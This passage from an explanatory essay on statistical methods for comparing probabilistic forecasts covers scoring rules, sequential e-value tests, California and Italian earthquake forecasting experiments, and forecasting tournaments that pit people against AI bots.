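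The problem remains with only two forecasters at a time if each plays against the same reference model and the organizers then compare their winnings. Serafini and colleagues calculated what would happen with 10,000 cells that each had a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. One forecast was exactly right, its rival gave a third of the true chance, and the reference model gave five times the true chance. The researchers expressed a preference only when a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero.

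| Score | Prefers the true forecast | Prefers the rival | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| Log | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| Parimutuel against the reference | Less than 0.01% | 33% | 67% |

Comparisons using proper scores are usually inconclusive, even when the forecasts differ threefold, but they almost never favor the wrong forecast. The parimutuel comparison almost never identifies the right one, because its average score favors the wrong forecast. A confidence interval can't correct this, since it only measures the uncertainty in that average.

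### Rates and simulations

Some forecasts give only an expected number of events, without a probability for each possible count. The Poisson log score still works for them, even if the counts aren't Poisson. For a forecast λ and a true average m, its expected penalty is λ − m ln λ (apart from a term that doesn't depend on the forecast), which is lowest when λ equals m. Brehmer and colleagues place this penalty in a large family of scores for averages that also includes the squared error. These scores can again rank false forecasts differently. If the true average is 1, a forecast of 0.2 has a lower expected squared error than a forecast of 2, but a higher expected Poisson penalty. Some properties of a distribution have no such score. The variance alone has none, for example, but the mean and variance together do.

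Other models produce simulated earthquake catalogs but no formula for the likelihood. Analysts can still score a summary of each catalog, such as the number of earthquakes. The continuous ranked probability score works well here because it needs only simulations. The score is the average distance between the simulated values and the observed one, minus half the average distance between two simulated values drawn at random. Suppose four simulated catalogs contain 2, 5, 5 and 12 earthquakes, and 6 occur. The average distance from 6 is 3, and the average distance between two random draws is 3.75, so the score is 3 − 1.875, or 1.125. A rival model whose four catalogs all contain 8 earthquakes scores 2, which is worse because lower scores are better. In practice, analysts would use thousands of catalogs.

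Brehmer and colleagues show that a proper score for a summary of the pattern, such as the number of events, is also a proper score for the forecast of the whole pattern. However, a score based only on counts rates two models equally if they predict the same distribution of counts, even if one puts the earthquakes in the wrong places. Heinrich-Mertsching and colleagues' scores for patterns of events therefore use several summaries, including the local density of events and their tendency to cluster.

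### Looking at the results early

Forecast outcomes usually arrive one at a time, but an ordinary paired t-test has a 5% error rate only if it is run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Checking the scores along the way and stopping when one forecast is significantly ahead raises the error rate, because each extra test is another chance to reject equal skill by luck. If someone tests after every outcome and never stops collecting data, the t-test will eventually reject equal skill even when the forecasts are equally good.

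Even a few extra tests before all the outcomes are in can cause too many false rejections. Henzi and Ziegel simulated 600 outcomes for two equally good forecasts and applied a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. When they also tested after 150, 300 and 450 outcomes and stopped at the first significant result, the test wrongly rejected 12% of the time. They point out that researchers can do the same thing unintentionally by trying a method on a small part of the data and continuing only if the results are promising.

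The running likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem. In the 40-question example, each question multiplies the ratio by 1.8 if A favored the actual outcome and by 0.2 if it didn't. If B is true, these two cases are equally likely, so the expected multiplier is 1, as it was for the ignorant forecaster with an informed rival.

We can think of the ratio as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1, makes a fair bet on every question, and plans to stop on reaching 20. No stopping rule can make a series of fair bets profitable on average, so the expected final wealth is at most 1, and the chance of reaching 20 can't exceed 1/20. The earlier limit applied only at the end of a test, but this limit, called Ville's inequality, covers the chance that the ratio *ever* reaches 20, so we can check after every question. In this example, the chance is between 2.8% and 5%. It is below 5% because the ratio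 usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test works the same way, except that it also accepts the null hypothesis if the ratio falls to a lower limit. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that the two tests are equivalent without that limit. The test can also be fast. According to *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026), the ratio takes an average of about (ln b)/μ observations to reach a threshold b, where μ is the average growth of the log ratio per observation. If A is true, μ is 0.37, so the ratio should reach 20 after about eight questions.

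But the null hypothesis is still that B is true, so rejecting it doesn't show that A is better. Suppose the real chances are 70% and 30%, so that B has the better expected log score. The expected multiplier is then 1.32, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. The ratio eventually falls toward zero, but about 60% of the time it reaches 20 first. Someone who stopped at 20 would correctly reject B, but switching to A would give them a worse expected log score.

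### A bet on which forecast scores better

Henzi and Ziegel change the bet so that it is fair or unfavorable whenever B scores at least as well as A. The result is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The e-value for one question is

1 + λ × (A's lead over B) / (B's lead if the outcome favors B)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gambler's wealth at stake. On the Brier score, A leads by 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 when it leans the right way, and B leads by 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 when A misses. With a stake of one third, the wealth rises by a factor of 1.14 or falls by a factor of 0.67. When A leans the right way exactly 70% of the time, the two forecasts have equal expected Brier scores and the bet is fair.

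The gambler's wealth grows fastest, on average, if the stake matches the true probability. Nobody knows that probability, so in their application Henzi and Ziegel used a value three quarters of the way from the forecast favored under the null hypothesis to the other forecast. For our forecasts this is 80%. A bad guess makes the test less powerful but doesn't increase the rate of false rejections.

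With the best stake, the e-value is again a likelihood ratio, but its denominator replaces B's probability with the probability at which the two forecasts score equally well.

| Null hypothesis | Probability in the denominator | Multiplier if A leans the right way | Multiplier if A misses | Value after 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is true | 50% | 1.80 | 0.20 | 377 |
| B's Brier score is at least as good | 70% | 1.14 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
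| B's log score is at least as good | 73.2% | 1.09 | 0.75 | 1.6 |

The evidence that B is false is overwhelming, but there is hardly any evidence that A is better. The paired t-test led to the same conclusion.

### Better sometimes or better on average

Henzi and Ziegel applied the test to rain forecasts for the airports of Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich. The forecasts came from statistical methods that correct weather model output. Henzi and Ziegel had ten years of data and kept half for testing. For next-day forecasts in Brussels, a flexible regression method had an average Brier score of 0.107, and a simplified logistic regression had 0.118. The e-value against the logistic method was about 5 billion, and the Diebold–Mariano test's p-value was 0.00001.

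The two tests gave different results for the three-day forecasts for Zurich. The logistic and flexible methods both had an average Brier score of 0.121, and the Diebold–Mariano p-value was 0.44, yet the e-value was 32. The results differ because the e-value tests the null hypothesis that the logistic method's expected score is at least as good as the flexible method's on *every* occasion. The large e-value is evidence that the flexible method was better on some occasions, which is compatible with a tie overall.

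In an extreme example from Choe and Ramdas, one forecaster has an expected lead of 0.1 every Sunday and trails by 1 on every other day. Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that the second forecaster is always at least as good. A powerful test will eventually reject it, although the second forecaster is clearly the better choice. The test suits comparisons where even occasional superiority matters, such as a new method against an established benchmark.

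Choe and Ramdas therefore test the average lead. Their e-value has the form

exp( λ Σδ − ψ(λ) V )

where δ is the difference in scores on a question, V measures how much the differences vary, and ψ(λ) sets the penalty for that variation. V adds up the squared distance of each difference from a guess made beforehand, which is usually the average of the earlier differences. If the average expected lead has never been above zero, the expected value of this quantity is at most 1 whenever we stop.

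A simple version with the Brier score uses a guess of zero throughout and sets λ to 0.4. A's total lead on the 40 questions is 3.2 and V is 4.35. Since no difference exceeds 0.56 in size, ψ(0.4) is 0.117. The exponent is 1.28 − 0.51 = 0.77, which gives an e-value of 2.2. In practice, Choe and Ramdas average over many values of λ so they don't have to guess a good one.

The same calculation gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals for the average lead up to each point in time. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true average lead up to that point, so a user can watch the intervals and stop at any time. The method makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise, but the scores must be bounded. The log score is unbounded, so for yes/no events Choe and Ramdas divide each difference in scores by the largest lead the first forecaster could have had on that question.

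They compared two forecasters of 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, the website FiveThirtyEight and probabilities derived from betting odds. The betting odds had the better average Brier score, with a final 95% interval of 0.0006 to 0.0027 for their lead. The e-value was 2,979, far above the 40 needed for a 2.5% error rate in each direction. The lead is small in absolute terms, but baseball games are hard to predict. A forecast of 50% for every game trailed the betting odds by only about 0.009, and FiveThirtyEight's deficit was nearly a fifth of that. The betting odds also won on the rescaled log score.

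Choe and Ramdas also reanalyzed the airport forecasts. For next-day rain in Frankfurt, Henzi and Ziegel's e-value against the simplified logistic regression was about 160 billion. Choe and Ramdas did not find significant evidence, even at the 10% level, that the flexible method was better on average. The Diebold–Mariano test had given a one-sided p-value of 0.02 for the average difference, so part of the contrast is due to the sequential method's lower power.

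### What early stopping costs

A test that allows stopping at any time has more chances to raise a false alarm than a test at a fixed sample size. Correcting for this gives it less power with the same data. Suppose the real chances in our example are 80% and 20%. A one-sided t-test at the 5% level needs about 220 questions for an 80% chance of finding that A has the better log score, and Henzi and Ziegel's test needs roughly 350. But their test can stop earlier when the evidence is strong. If A's own probabilities are right, it stops after about 60 questions on average, while a t-test planned for 220 questions has to wait for all 220 outcomes. In the airport data, one comparison passed an e-value of 10 after 9% of the observations.

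The test has less power for forecasts made further ahead. For example, monthly forecasts of inflation 12 months ahead overlap, so multiplying their e-values no longer gives a valid test. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) instead split the series into 12 interleaved ones, each with forecasts a year apart, and average the highest values that the 12 series have reached. For a 5% error rate, this average must reach about 135 instead of 20.

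Grob and colleagues use e-values to check the calibration of single forecasts, following *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021). In forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, they found that miscalibration was concentrated in distinct episodes. One family of models was overconfident during the 2008 financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests on the full sample often missed such episodes, partly because opposite errors can cancel.

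Rare misses distort the Diebold–Mariano test, and they also make sequential comparisons slow. Coelho's confidence sequence for comparing prediction intervals needs about ten times as many forecasts for 99% intervals as for 90% intervals, because misses are ten times rarer. Coelho proves that for some pairs of forecasts no test can improve on this rate. With a simpler method that uses only the largest possible score difference, going from 90% to 99% intervals would take about a hundred times as many forecasts.

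Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days. Coelho finds that, without assumptions about how large losses can be, a test comparing two forecasts of it can show that the less cautious forecast is worse, but never that it is better, however much data is collected. This is because a single enormous loss that hasn't happened yet could reverse the ranking.

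## What the tests found in earthquake forecasting experiments

The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment in California ran from 2006 to 2010. Turcotte, Holliday and Rundle describe it in *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts* as the first competitive comparison of earthquake forecasts made in advance. The most successful forecast came from the seismologists Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson. It smooths the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981, assuming that larger earthquakes tend to occur where small ones do. It later became a benchmark for newer models, although it failed the N-test in some periods.

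### The design of the California experiment

Research groups submitted 17 forecasts before the experiment began on 1 January 2006. Each gave the expected number of earthquakes over five years in every cell of a common grid, which covered California and about one degree around it. Only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more counted. Twelve forecasts covered main shocks only, and five included aftershocks. Schorlemmer and colleagues explain that no physical measurement distinguishes a main shock from an aftershock, so the organizers agreed beforehand on an algorithm for removing aftershocks from the catalog.

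Groups that lacked the data to forecast the whole region could mask the cells where their method did not apply, and the consistency tests ignored those cells. The ratio test used only cells that neither forecast had masked. Masking spared modelers a penalty for places outside their model's scope, but different pairs of forecasts were therefore compared on different sets of earthquakes.

One team submitted corrected forecasts in November 2006, and these were compared with rival forecasts only on later earthquakes. On those earthquakes, the ratio test rejected the team's original main-shock forecast against every rival, but rejected the corrected version only against Helmstetter's (at the 0.025 level).

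### Results at half time

Twelve earthquakes, nine of them main shocks, occurred in the first two and a half years. The organizers halved the five-year forecasts and tested them on these earthquakes. Five of the 12 main-shock forecasts failed the N-test, all because they predicted too many main shocks. One of the five, which used measurements of ground movement, predicted 12 in its part of southern California, where only two occurred.

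All 12 forecasts passed the L-test. The five that failed the N-test had the highest L-test results, with observed log-likelihoods above at least 99% of the simulated values. Ranking the forecasts by L-test result would therefore have put the worst overpredictions at the top.

The organizers then applied the ratio test to the seven main-shock forecasts that had passed both consistency tests, which made 21 pairs.

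| Forecast | Share of simulated log-likelihoods below the observed one (L-test) | Rivals rejected against it | Rivals it was rejected against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmstetter | 0.72 | 6 | 0 |
| Wiemer–Schorlemmer | 0.64 | 5 | 1 |
| Shen | 0.97 | 4 | 2 |
| Kagan | 0.97 | 2 | 3 |
| Ward (ground movement) | 0.99 | 2 | 3 |
| Ward (fault simulation) | 0.73 | 1 | 5 |
| Ebel (uncorrected) | 0.15 | 0 | 6 |

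The ratio test rejected exactly one of the two forecasts in 20 of the 21 pairs. The results also ranked the forecasts in a consistent order, with Helmstetter's forecast first, whereas the L-test would have ranked it fifth.

Little evidence supported this ranking. Four of the seven forecasts covered only southern California, so 18 of the 21 comparisons used at most two earthquakes. The ratio test can reject a forecast on so little data because it checks whether the forecast's own simulations would produce the observed ratio. A paired t-test on two earthquakes would need a t value of 12.7 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

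Counting individual successes would have made the Wiemer–Schorlemmer forecast the winner instead. This forecast, which assumes that the balance between small and large earthquakes varies from place to place, had the highest rate of any forecast at four of the nine main shocks, compared with three for Helmstetter's.

Helmstetter's lead was more stable than the consistency results. In the tests that started in November 2006, two forecasts failed the N-test instead of five, but the ratio test still rejected all the remaining forecasts when compared with Helmstetter's.

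### After five and ten years

Thirty-one earthquakes had occurred by the end of 2010, including the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake in Baja California. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) kept the consistency tests but compared the forecasts by information gain. Helmstetter's forecast was the best with or without aftershocks. CSEP's later evaluations used the paired T-test and W-test instead of the ratio test.

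In *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models II*, Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2014) tried to improve on Helmstetter's forecast by combining it with others. They multiplied its rate in each cell by a factor that rose with the rate in a second forecast. For the whole region, the best second forecast was a model of fault and plate movements, which raised the log-likelihood by 11.4 over the 31 earthquakes, or about 0.25 per earthquake after a penalty for the three fitted parameters. But the researchers had fitted the combination to the same earthquakes, and they warned that such a penalty is a poor substitute for a test on new ones. According to Bayona and colleagues, combinations of forecasts with unchanging rates have since done worse than their component models in prospective tests.

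Strader and colleagues extended the main-shock test to 2015 and added two forecasts that the US Geological Survey had developed for hazard assessment. The table compares one of these, UCERF2, with Helmstetter's forecast.

| Period | Main shocks | UCERF2 on the N-test and S-test | Helmstetter on the N-test and S-test | Paired tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 17 | Passes both | Passes both | Helmstetter better |
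| 2011–2015 | 12 | Passes both | Fails N-test (too high) | No significant difference |
| 2006–2015 | 29 | Passes both | Fails N-test (too high) | Helmstetter better |
| 1967–2006 | 179 | Fails both (total too low) | Passes both | Helmstetter better |

Over the ten years from 2006, UCERF2 passed the consistency tests and Helmstetter's forecast failed one, yet Helmstetter's was significantly better. UCERF2 may even have had an advantage in the first five years, because the Geological Survey was still developing it then. According to the paper's abstract, Helmstetter's forecast also did better in 2011–2015, but the detailed results show no significant difference for those years.

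The size of the error explains how this can happen. Helmstetter's forecast expected about 42.3 main shocks in ten years, and 29 occurred. A Poisson distribution gives 29 or fewer a probability of about 2%, just low enough to fail. If the forecast had kept the same map but had the right total, its log-likelihood would have been higher by

42.3 − 29 − 29 ln(42.3/29) = 2.4

or only 0.08 per earthquake. A modest advantage in forecasting locations is enough to make up for that. Turcotte and colleagues separate a forecast's number of earthquakes from their locations when they score it, which makes such trade-offs easier to see.

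The 40-year results are weaker evidence because the modelers had used earthquakes from those years to build their forecasts. UCERF2's developers also removed aftershocks with an algorithm that tends to remove more earthquakes than the one the testers used, which may explain the forecast's low total.

Five years was too short for a reliable N-test result. Of the 12 RELM forecasts that Strader and colleagues tested, 11 predicted too many earthquakes in 2011–2015, compared with four in 2006–2010, although the forecasts had not changed. In the second period, each southern California forecast could be tested against only three or four earthquakes, and the W-test can't reach significance with fewer than five.

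### Regional models against a global one

Seismologists expected regional models to beat global models easily because regional models can use detailed local data. *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2023) tested this on earthquakes from 2014 to 2021. It compared 19 regional models with GEAR1, a global model that combines past earthquakes with measurements of how fast the Earth's crust is deforming.

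| Region | Earthquakes | Best model | GEAR1's rank | Information gain per earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 38 | Helmstetter | 2 | About 1.0 over GEAR1 |
| New Zealand | 47 | GEAR1 | 1 | About 0.5 over the national hazard model |
| Italy | 11 | Relative intensity, a map of past activity | 3 | About 0.7 over GEAR1 |

A gain of 1.0 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 per earthquake, so Helmstetter's lead in California was large.

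In New Zealand, GEAR1 used data on earthquakes up to 2013, including a sequence in Cook Strait that year, while the data for the regional models ended in 2006 or earlier. Some of the test earthquakes struck the same area in 2016. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of GEAR1's method from the value of the extra years of data.

The Italian ranking is the least certain. Other models did better in an earlier test covering 2009–2014, mainly because a single sequence in Emilia in 2012 included 11 qualifying earthquakes, as many as the whole later test. The confidence intervals in all three regions also came from the T-test, which underestimates the uncertainty.

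The models with the highest spatial scores had moderately concentrated maps. Bayona and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a uniform map and close to 1 for a map with nearly all its earthquakes in a few cells. These models had values between about 0.6 and 0.75.

### Two scores, two winners in Italy

*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* replaces the likelihood tests with average scores, where lower is better. It compares five models that forecast the expected number of earthquakes in Italy over the next seven days, using 5,514 days of forecasts from 2005 to 2020. LM, FCM and LG are individual models, and SMA and LRWA are weighted averages of those three.

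| Model | Poisson score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| LM | 2.71 | **0.8407** |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 |
| SMA | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| LRWA | **2.69** | 0.8421 |

LRWA performs best on the Poisson score and LM on squared error. Like the Brier score, squared error gives equal weight to users with different thresholds for taking a precaution, while the Poisson score weights each threshold θ by 1/θ. In practice, thresholds for short-term earthquake precautions are very small, which is a reason to prefer the Poisson score here. But the top three models differ little on that score, and the strictest of the paired comparisons described earlier showed only that LG was worse than other models.

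### Eleven years of next-day forecasts

From 2007 to 2018, CSEP also ran models that issued a new forecast for California every midnight. The modelers submitted their software, and the testing center ran it automatically. In 2025, Serafini and colleagues released a database of more than 50,000 of these forecasts, from 25 models by nine research groups. Developers can use it to compare a new model with the old ones on the same earthquakes.

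Such a comparison is no longer prospective, because the earthquakes are already known. Serafini and colleagues therefore ask developers to train new models only on earthquakes before 2008 and to base each day's forecast only on earthquakes before that day. They advise against comparing models with consistency tests, so their tutorial compares them using scores instead.

Bayona and colleagues published a full evaluation in August 2026. Most of the models belong to two families. In the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) models, every earthquake temporarily raises the rate of further earthquakes nearby, and these increases add to a background rate. The Short-Term Earthquake Probability (STEP) models use the higher of the background rate and the aftershock rate, and adjust their parameters to each sequence as it develops.

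The main evaluation covered 21 models of earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. Only two passed the N-test with a Poisson distribution, but 20 passed with a negative binomial distribution, which allows for clustering. Each model's expected total was the same in both versions, so the result for 18 models depended only on which distribution the testers assumed. Fifteen of the 21 models passed a test of earthquake locations that pooled the results from every day with an earthquake.

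The researchers used Helmstetter's unchanging forecast as the benchmark. They divided each model's total lead over it in yes/no log score by the number of active cells, meaning cells with at least one earthquake. They analyzed six periods separately because models joined and left the experiment.

| Period | Most informative model | Gain per active cell |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 – January 2009 | STEP | 1.25 |
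| January 2009 – September 2010 | STEP and the first ETAS model | 5.85 |
| September 2010 – July 2012 | A newer version of STEP | 2.12 |
| July – October 2012 | STEP | 0.81 (not significant) |
| January 2013 – July 2016 | An average of ETAS and a smoothing model | 4.16 |
| October 2016 – August 2018 | A newer ETAS model | 1.91 |

STEP and the first ETAS model had some of the poorest maps in the consistency tests. STEP concentrated its aftershocks in too few cells, and ETAS spread them too widely. Yet these were the two most informative models in the period that included the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, because even an inaccurate map of the aftershocks is much better than a forecast that leaves them out.

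The ETAS model's excessive smoothing was also hard to detect from single sequences. The model passed the spatial test in the first week of each of the four major sequences, with observed log-likelihoods higher than 67% to 99% of the simulated values. The flaw became clear when the researchers pooled many days and found that the observed log-likelihoods ranked near the top of the simulated values too often. STEP failed the spatial test in the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence.

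The ranking of ETAS and STEP after that earthquake depends on the score. Bayona and colleagues found a slight advantage for ETAS in the yes/no log score. Serafini and colleagues used the Kagan information score and found that STEP was consistently ahead in the following weeks.

Consistency tests were better at finding a likely software error. One model of larger earthquakes forecast a long-term rate about 4,600 times the rate its developers had reported for it. Bayona and colleagues recommend reviewing the code.

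All the models predicted too few earthquakes on the days when the four major sequences began, because the midnight forecasts came before the earthquakes that started those sequences. Over the next two weeks, more than 80% of the models were consistent with the daily counts in three of the four sequences. After El Mayor–Cucapah, the available models kept predicting too few aftershocks for the first two days.

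### Stark's objection to random earthquakes

The statistician Philip Stark objects to the random models behind many tests of earthquake prediction. These tests typically hold the predictions fixed, simulate earthquakes at random, and count how often the predictions succeed by luck. But many predictions are responses to earlier earthquakes. For example, someone could predict after every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more that another at least as large will strike nearby within 21 days. Because earthquakes cluster, this rule will succeed more often than it would with random earthquakes, so its results would count as evidence of significant skill even though anyone could follow it.

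Stark prefers to treat the actual earthquakes as fixed and compare a method's success with that of a simple rule like this one. In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022), he argues more broadly that many widely used models amount to "an elaborate means of making up numbers".

The objection about responding to earthquakes doesn't apply to the five-year RELM forecasts, which never changed. Paired comparisons also avoid part of the problem, because they don't require a true model of earthquakes.

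Stark's point does apply to Helmstetter's forecast, the benchmark for the next-day models. It contains no information about recent earthquakes, so a model can gain a lot over it by raising its rates after a large earthquake. A simple aftershock rule would be a harder test. Direct comparisons between aftershock models show much smaller differences. One ETAS model that used earthquakes down to magnitude 2 gained only 0.30 per active cell over a version that stopped at magnitude 3.

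In *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer suggest treating ETAS as the null model and note that Stark proposed something similar in 1997. But there are now many versions of ETAS, and seismologists have not agreed on one.

### Influence on hazard models

Schorlemmer helped design the California experiment, but he and Schoenberg acknowledge that it is sometimes unclear whether anyone uses CSEP's results. The third version of the official California forecast, UCERF3, includes Helmstetter's model as one option for earthquakes away from the known faults. But most of the hazard comes from forecasts of large earthquakes on faults, and Schoenberg and Schorlemmer know of no case where CSEP has influenced that part of a hazard model.

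One reason is that CSEP treats an earthquake as a point on a map, while a hazard model forecasts the rupture of a whole section of fault. Another is that large earthquakes are infrequent. Strader and colleagues had only four main shocks of magnitude 6 or more in ten years of Californian data, too few to test forecasts of the earthquakes that matter most for building codes. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer recommend testing worldwide, with larger cells where earthquakes are rare.

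They also object that the log-likelihood rewards forecasting a magnitude 3 earthquake as much as a magnitude 7. They propose Q as one alternative, defined as the average forecast rate at the times and places of the largest 5% of earthquakes, divided by the average rate overall. But Q is not a proper score. Suppose 70% of large earthquakes occur in one half of a region and 30% in the other. A forecast with the true shares has an expected Q of (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3)/0.5 = 1.16. A forecast that puts everything in the first half gets 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, even though 30% of the large earthquakes occur where it forecasts none. Their other suggestion, to calculate the information gain only for the earthquakes of most concern, avoids this problem if the testers fix the magnitude range in advance and include each forecast's expected total for that range.

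In CSEP's defense, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer argue that practitioners usually take decades to adopt scientific results. They also consider CSEP's testing far stricter than the norm elsewhere. They say many proposed wildfire forecasting models, for instance, would give the actual data a probability of zero. A model can still win a five-year CSEP test by luck, but prospective testing keeps modelers from fitting their forecasts to the outcomes.

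Scores are more closely linked to practice in short-term forecasting. Italy's operational system combines three of the models in the Italian comparison and continually updates their weights according to their past log-likelihoods. Agencies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States mainly use ETAS and STEP models for short-term forecasts. The 2026 results support that choice, although the agencies adopted these types of models before the full evaluation appeared.

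## Head-to-head comparison in forecasting tournaments

The Californian earthquake models make forecasts for a common grid over fixed periods. In tournaments on elections, prices and wars, however, one forecaster may answer 300 questions and another 70, on different days, and several questions may depend on the same event. A paired test still works when both forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time. Otherwise, tournament organizers must discard data or make assumptions about how each forecaster would have scored on the missing questions.

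### Different questions, different difficulty

Suppose Ann answers only questions where the true chance is 60%, and always says 60%. Her expected Brier score is 0.24, the best possible on those questions. Ben answers only questions where the true chance is 95%, and always says 85%. His expected score is about 0.06, which makes him look four times as good as Ann, even though her probabilities are exactly right and his are all 10 percentage points too low.

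When forecasters answer different questions, the simplest remedy is to compare two of them only on the questions both answered. This removes differences in difficulty and allows a paired test, but the result applies only to the shared questions. If forecasters mostly answer questions in their own fields, the shared questions may favor one forecaster. With three or more forecasters, each pair may share a different set of questions, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

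Metaculus uses a head-to-head score for such comparisons. If an event happens, A's score against B is

100 × ln(pA/pB)

which is the difference in their log scores multiplied by 100. The sharp forecaster's average lead of 0.148 over the even-odds forecaster becomes a score of 14.8.

The peer score extends head-to-head comparison to a crowd by comparing each forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. It lets organizers rank people who answered different questions, but it assumes that the competition is about equally strong on all of them. A mediocre forecaster can get a high peer score on questions that attract mostly beginners.

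Difficulty adjustment instead subtracts the score of a reference forecast on the same question. If a prediction market priced Ann's events at 60% and Ben's at 95%, the market's expected Brier scores would be 0.24 and 0.0475. Ann's adjusted score would be 0 and Ben's 0.01, which puts Ann ahead because lower is better. The comparison is fair only if the reference is equally good on both sets of questions. If the market priced Ann's events at 50%, its error would improve her adjusted score by 0.01.

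The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes two ways that ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, adjusts for question difficulty. ForecastBench uses the market's Brier score for questions from prediction markets and a two-way fixed effects model for questions generated from datasets. The model treats each squared error as the sum of a forecaster term, a question term and noise, and estimates all the terms together.

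This allows indirect comparisons. If A beats C by 0.03 on one set of questions and B beats C by 0.02 on another, A's estimated advantage over B is 0.01. That estimate is right only if C is equally skilled on both sets and a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's penalty. Language models get worse at current questions as their training data age, so ForecastBench excludes them from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

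*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench, reports that in the institute's own simulations, the rank correlation between forecasters' estimated and true rankings was 0.91 with the adjustment, 0.81 with peer scores and 0.64 with plain Brier scores (1 would be a perfect match). Adjusting for difficulty is clearly better than ignoring it, but errors in the adjustment add to the uncertainty of the comparison.

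### Questions about the same event

Sixteen elections on one night can carry much less information than sixteen unrelated events. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares two sets of forecasts from the day before the vote. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and Polymarket is a prediction market. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. (If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.)

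An average gap of 0.015 per race adds up to 0.24 over 16 races. Iowa contributed 0.09 of this, and Ohio and Michigan together contributed 0.08. In all three states, a Democrat won and the superforecasters had given that candidate a higher chance than the market had. Nearly three quarters of the lead therefore came from largely the same prediction, that Democrats would do better than the market had forecast. If Iowa alone had gone the other way, the average lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to 0.004. The superforecasters did outscore the market on these races, but a t-test that treated the races as 16 independent observations would overstate the evidence that the superforecasters are better.

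Metaculus reduces the weight of some questions whose outcomes may be correlated, which assumes that the organizers can recognize the connections. Another remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, keeping all the forecasts for each question together. On ForecastBench, a dataset question can ask about the same series at up to eight dates, so resampling individual forecasts would treat up to eight closely related results as separate evidence. Resampling whole questions still assumes that different questions are independent. The Senate races would require resampling entire elections, which is impossible with data from only one.

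Comparisons can also depend on one another because they use the same questions. Metaculus ran each of eight language models twice, once with standard settings and once with more reasoning, and the version with more reasoning won all eight times. A sign test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.004. But if that season's questions suited longer reasoning, the versions with more reasoning would have had an advantage in all eight comparisons, so these wins are weaker evidence than eight wins on separate sets of questions.

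### A perfect forecaster against a noisy one

Even when forecasters answer the same questions and the outcomes are independent, it can take hundreds of questions to identify the better forecaster. A simulation illustrates this by comparing a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with several noisy ones. In each of 1,000 runs, a computer draws 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, and then an outcome for each. To make a noisy forecast, it converts the true probability p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), adds a normally distributed, mean-zero error, and converts the result back to a probability. A paired t-test then compares each noisy forecaster's log scores with the perfect forecaster's.

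An error added to the log odds changes a forecast of 50% by more percentage points than a forecast of 95%. This is sensible because a move from 94.5% to 99.5% raises the odds from about 17 to 1 to 199 to 1, while a move from 50% to 55% raises them only from even to about 1.2 to 1.

The perfect forecaster's average log penalty was 0.501, and that of the noisiest forecaster, whose errors had a standard deviation of 1, was 0.581. With 100 questions, the t-test detected this difference less than half the time. The sample-size formula for paired tests gives the approximate number of questions needed for 80% power:

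| Standard deviation of the error in log odds | Average error in the stated probability | Expected deficit in log score per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 points | 0.080 | 225 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 points | 0.021 | 790 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 points | 0.0075 | 2,100 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 points | 0.0008 | 19,000 |

Halving the size of the errors roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. The better forecaster needs fewer questions just to finish ahead, but the ranking is still unreliable. In a 50-question tournament, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and the forecaster with errors half as large did so about 24% of the time.

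### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs seasonal tournaments for AI forecasting systems, or bots, and has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. The tournament design described in its *FutureEval Spring Results* avoids several of the problems above. Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random from the bots' questions, and it hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots had the last hour and a half. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed.

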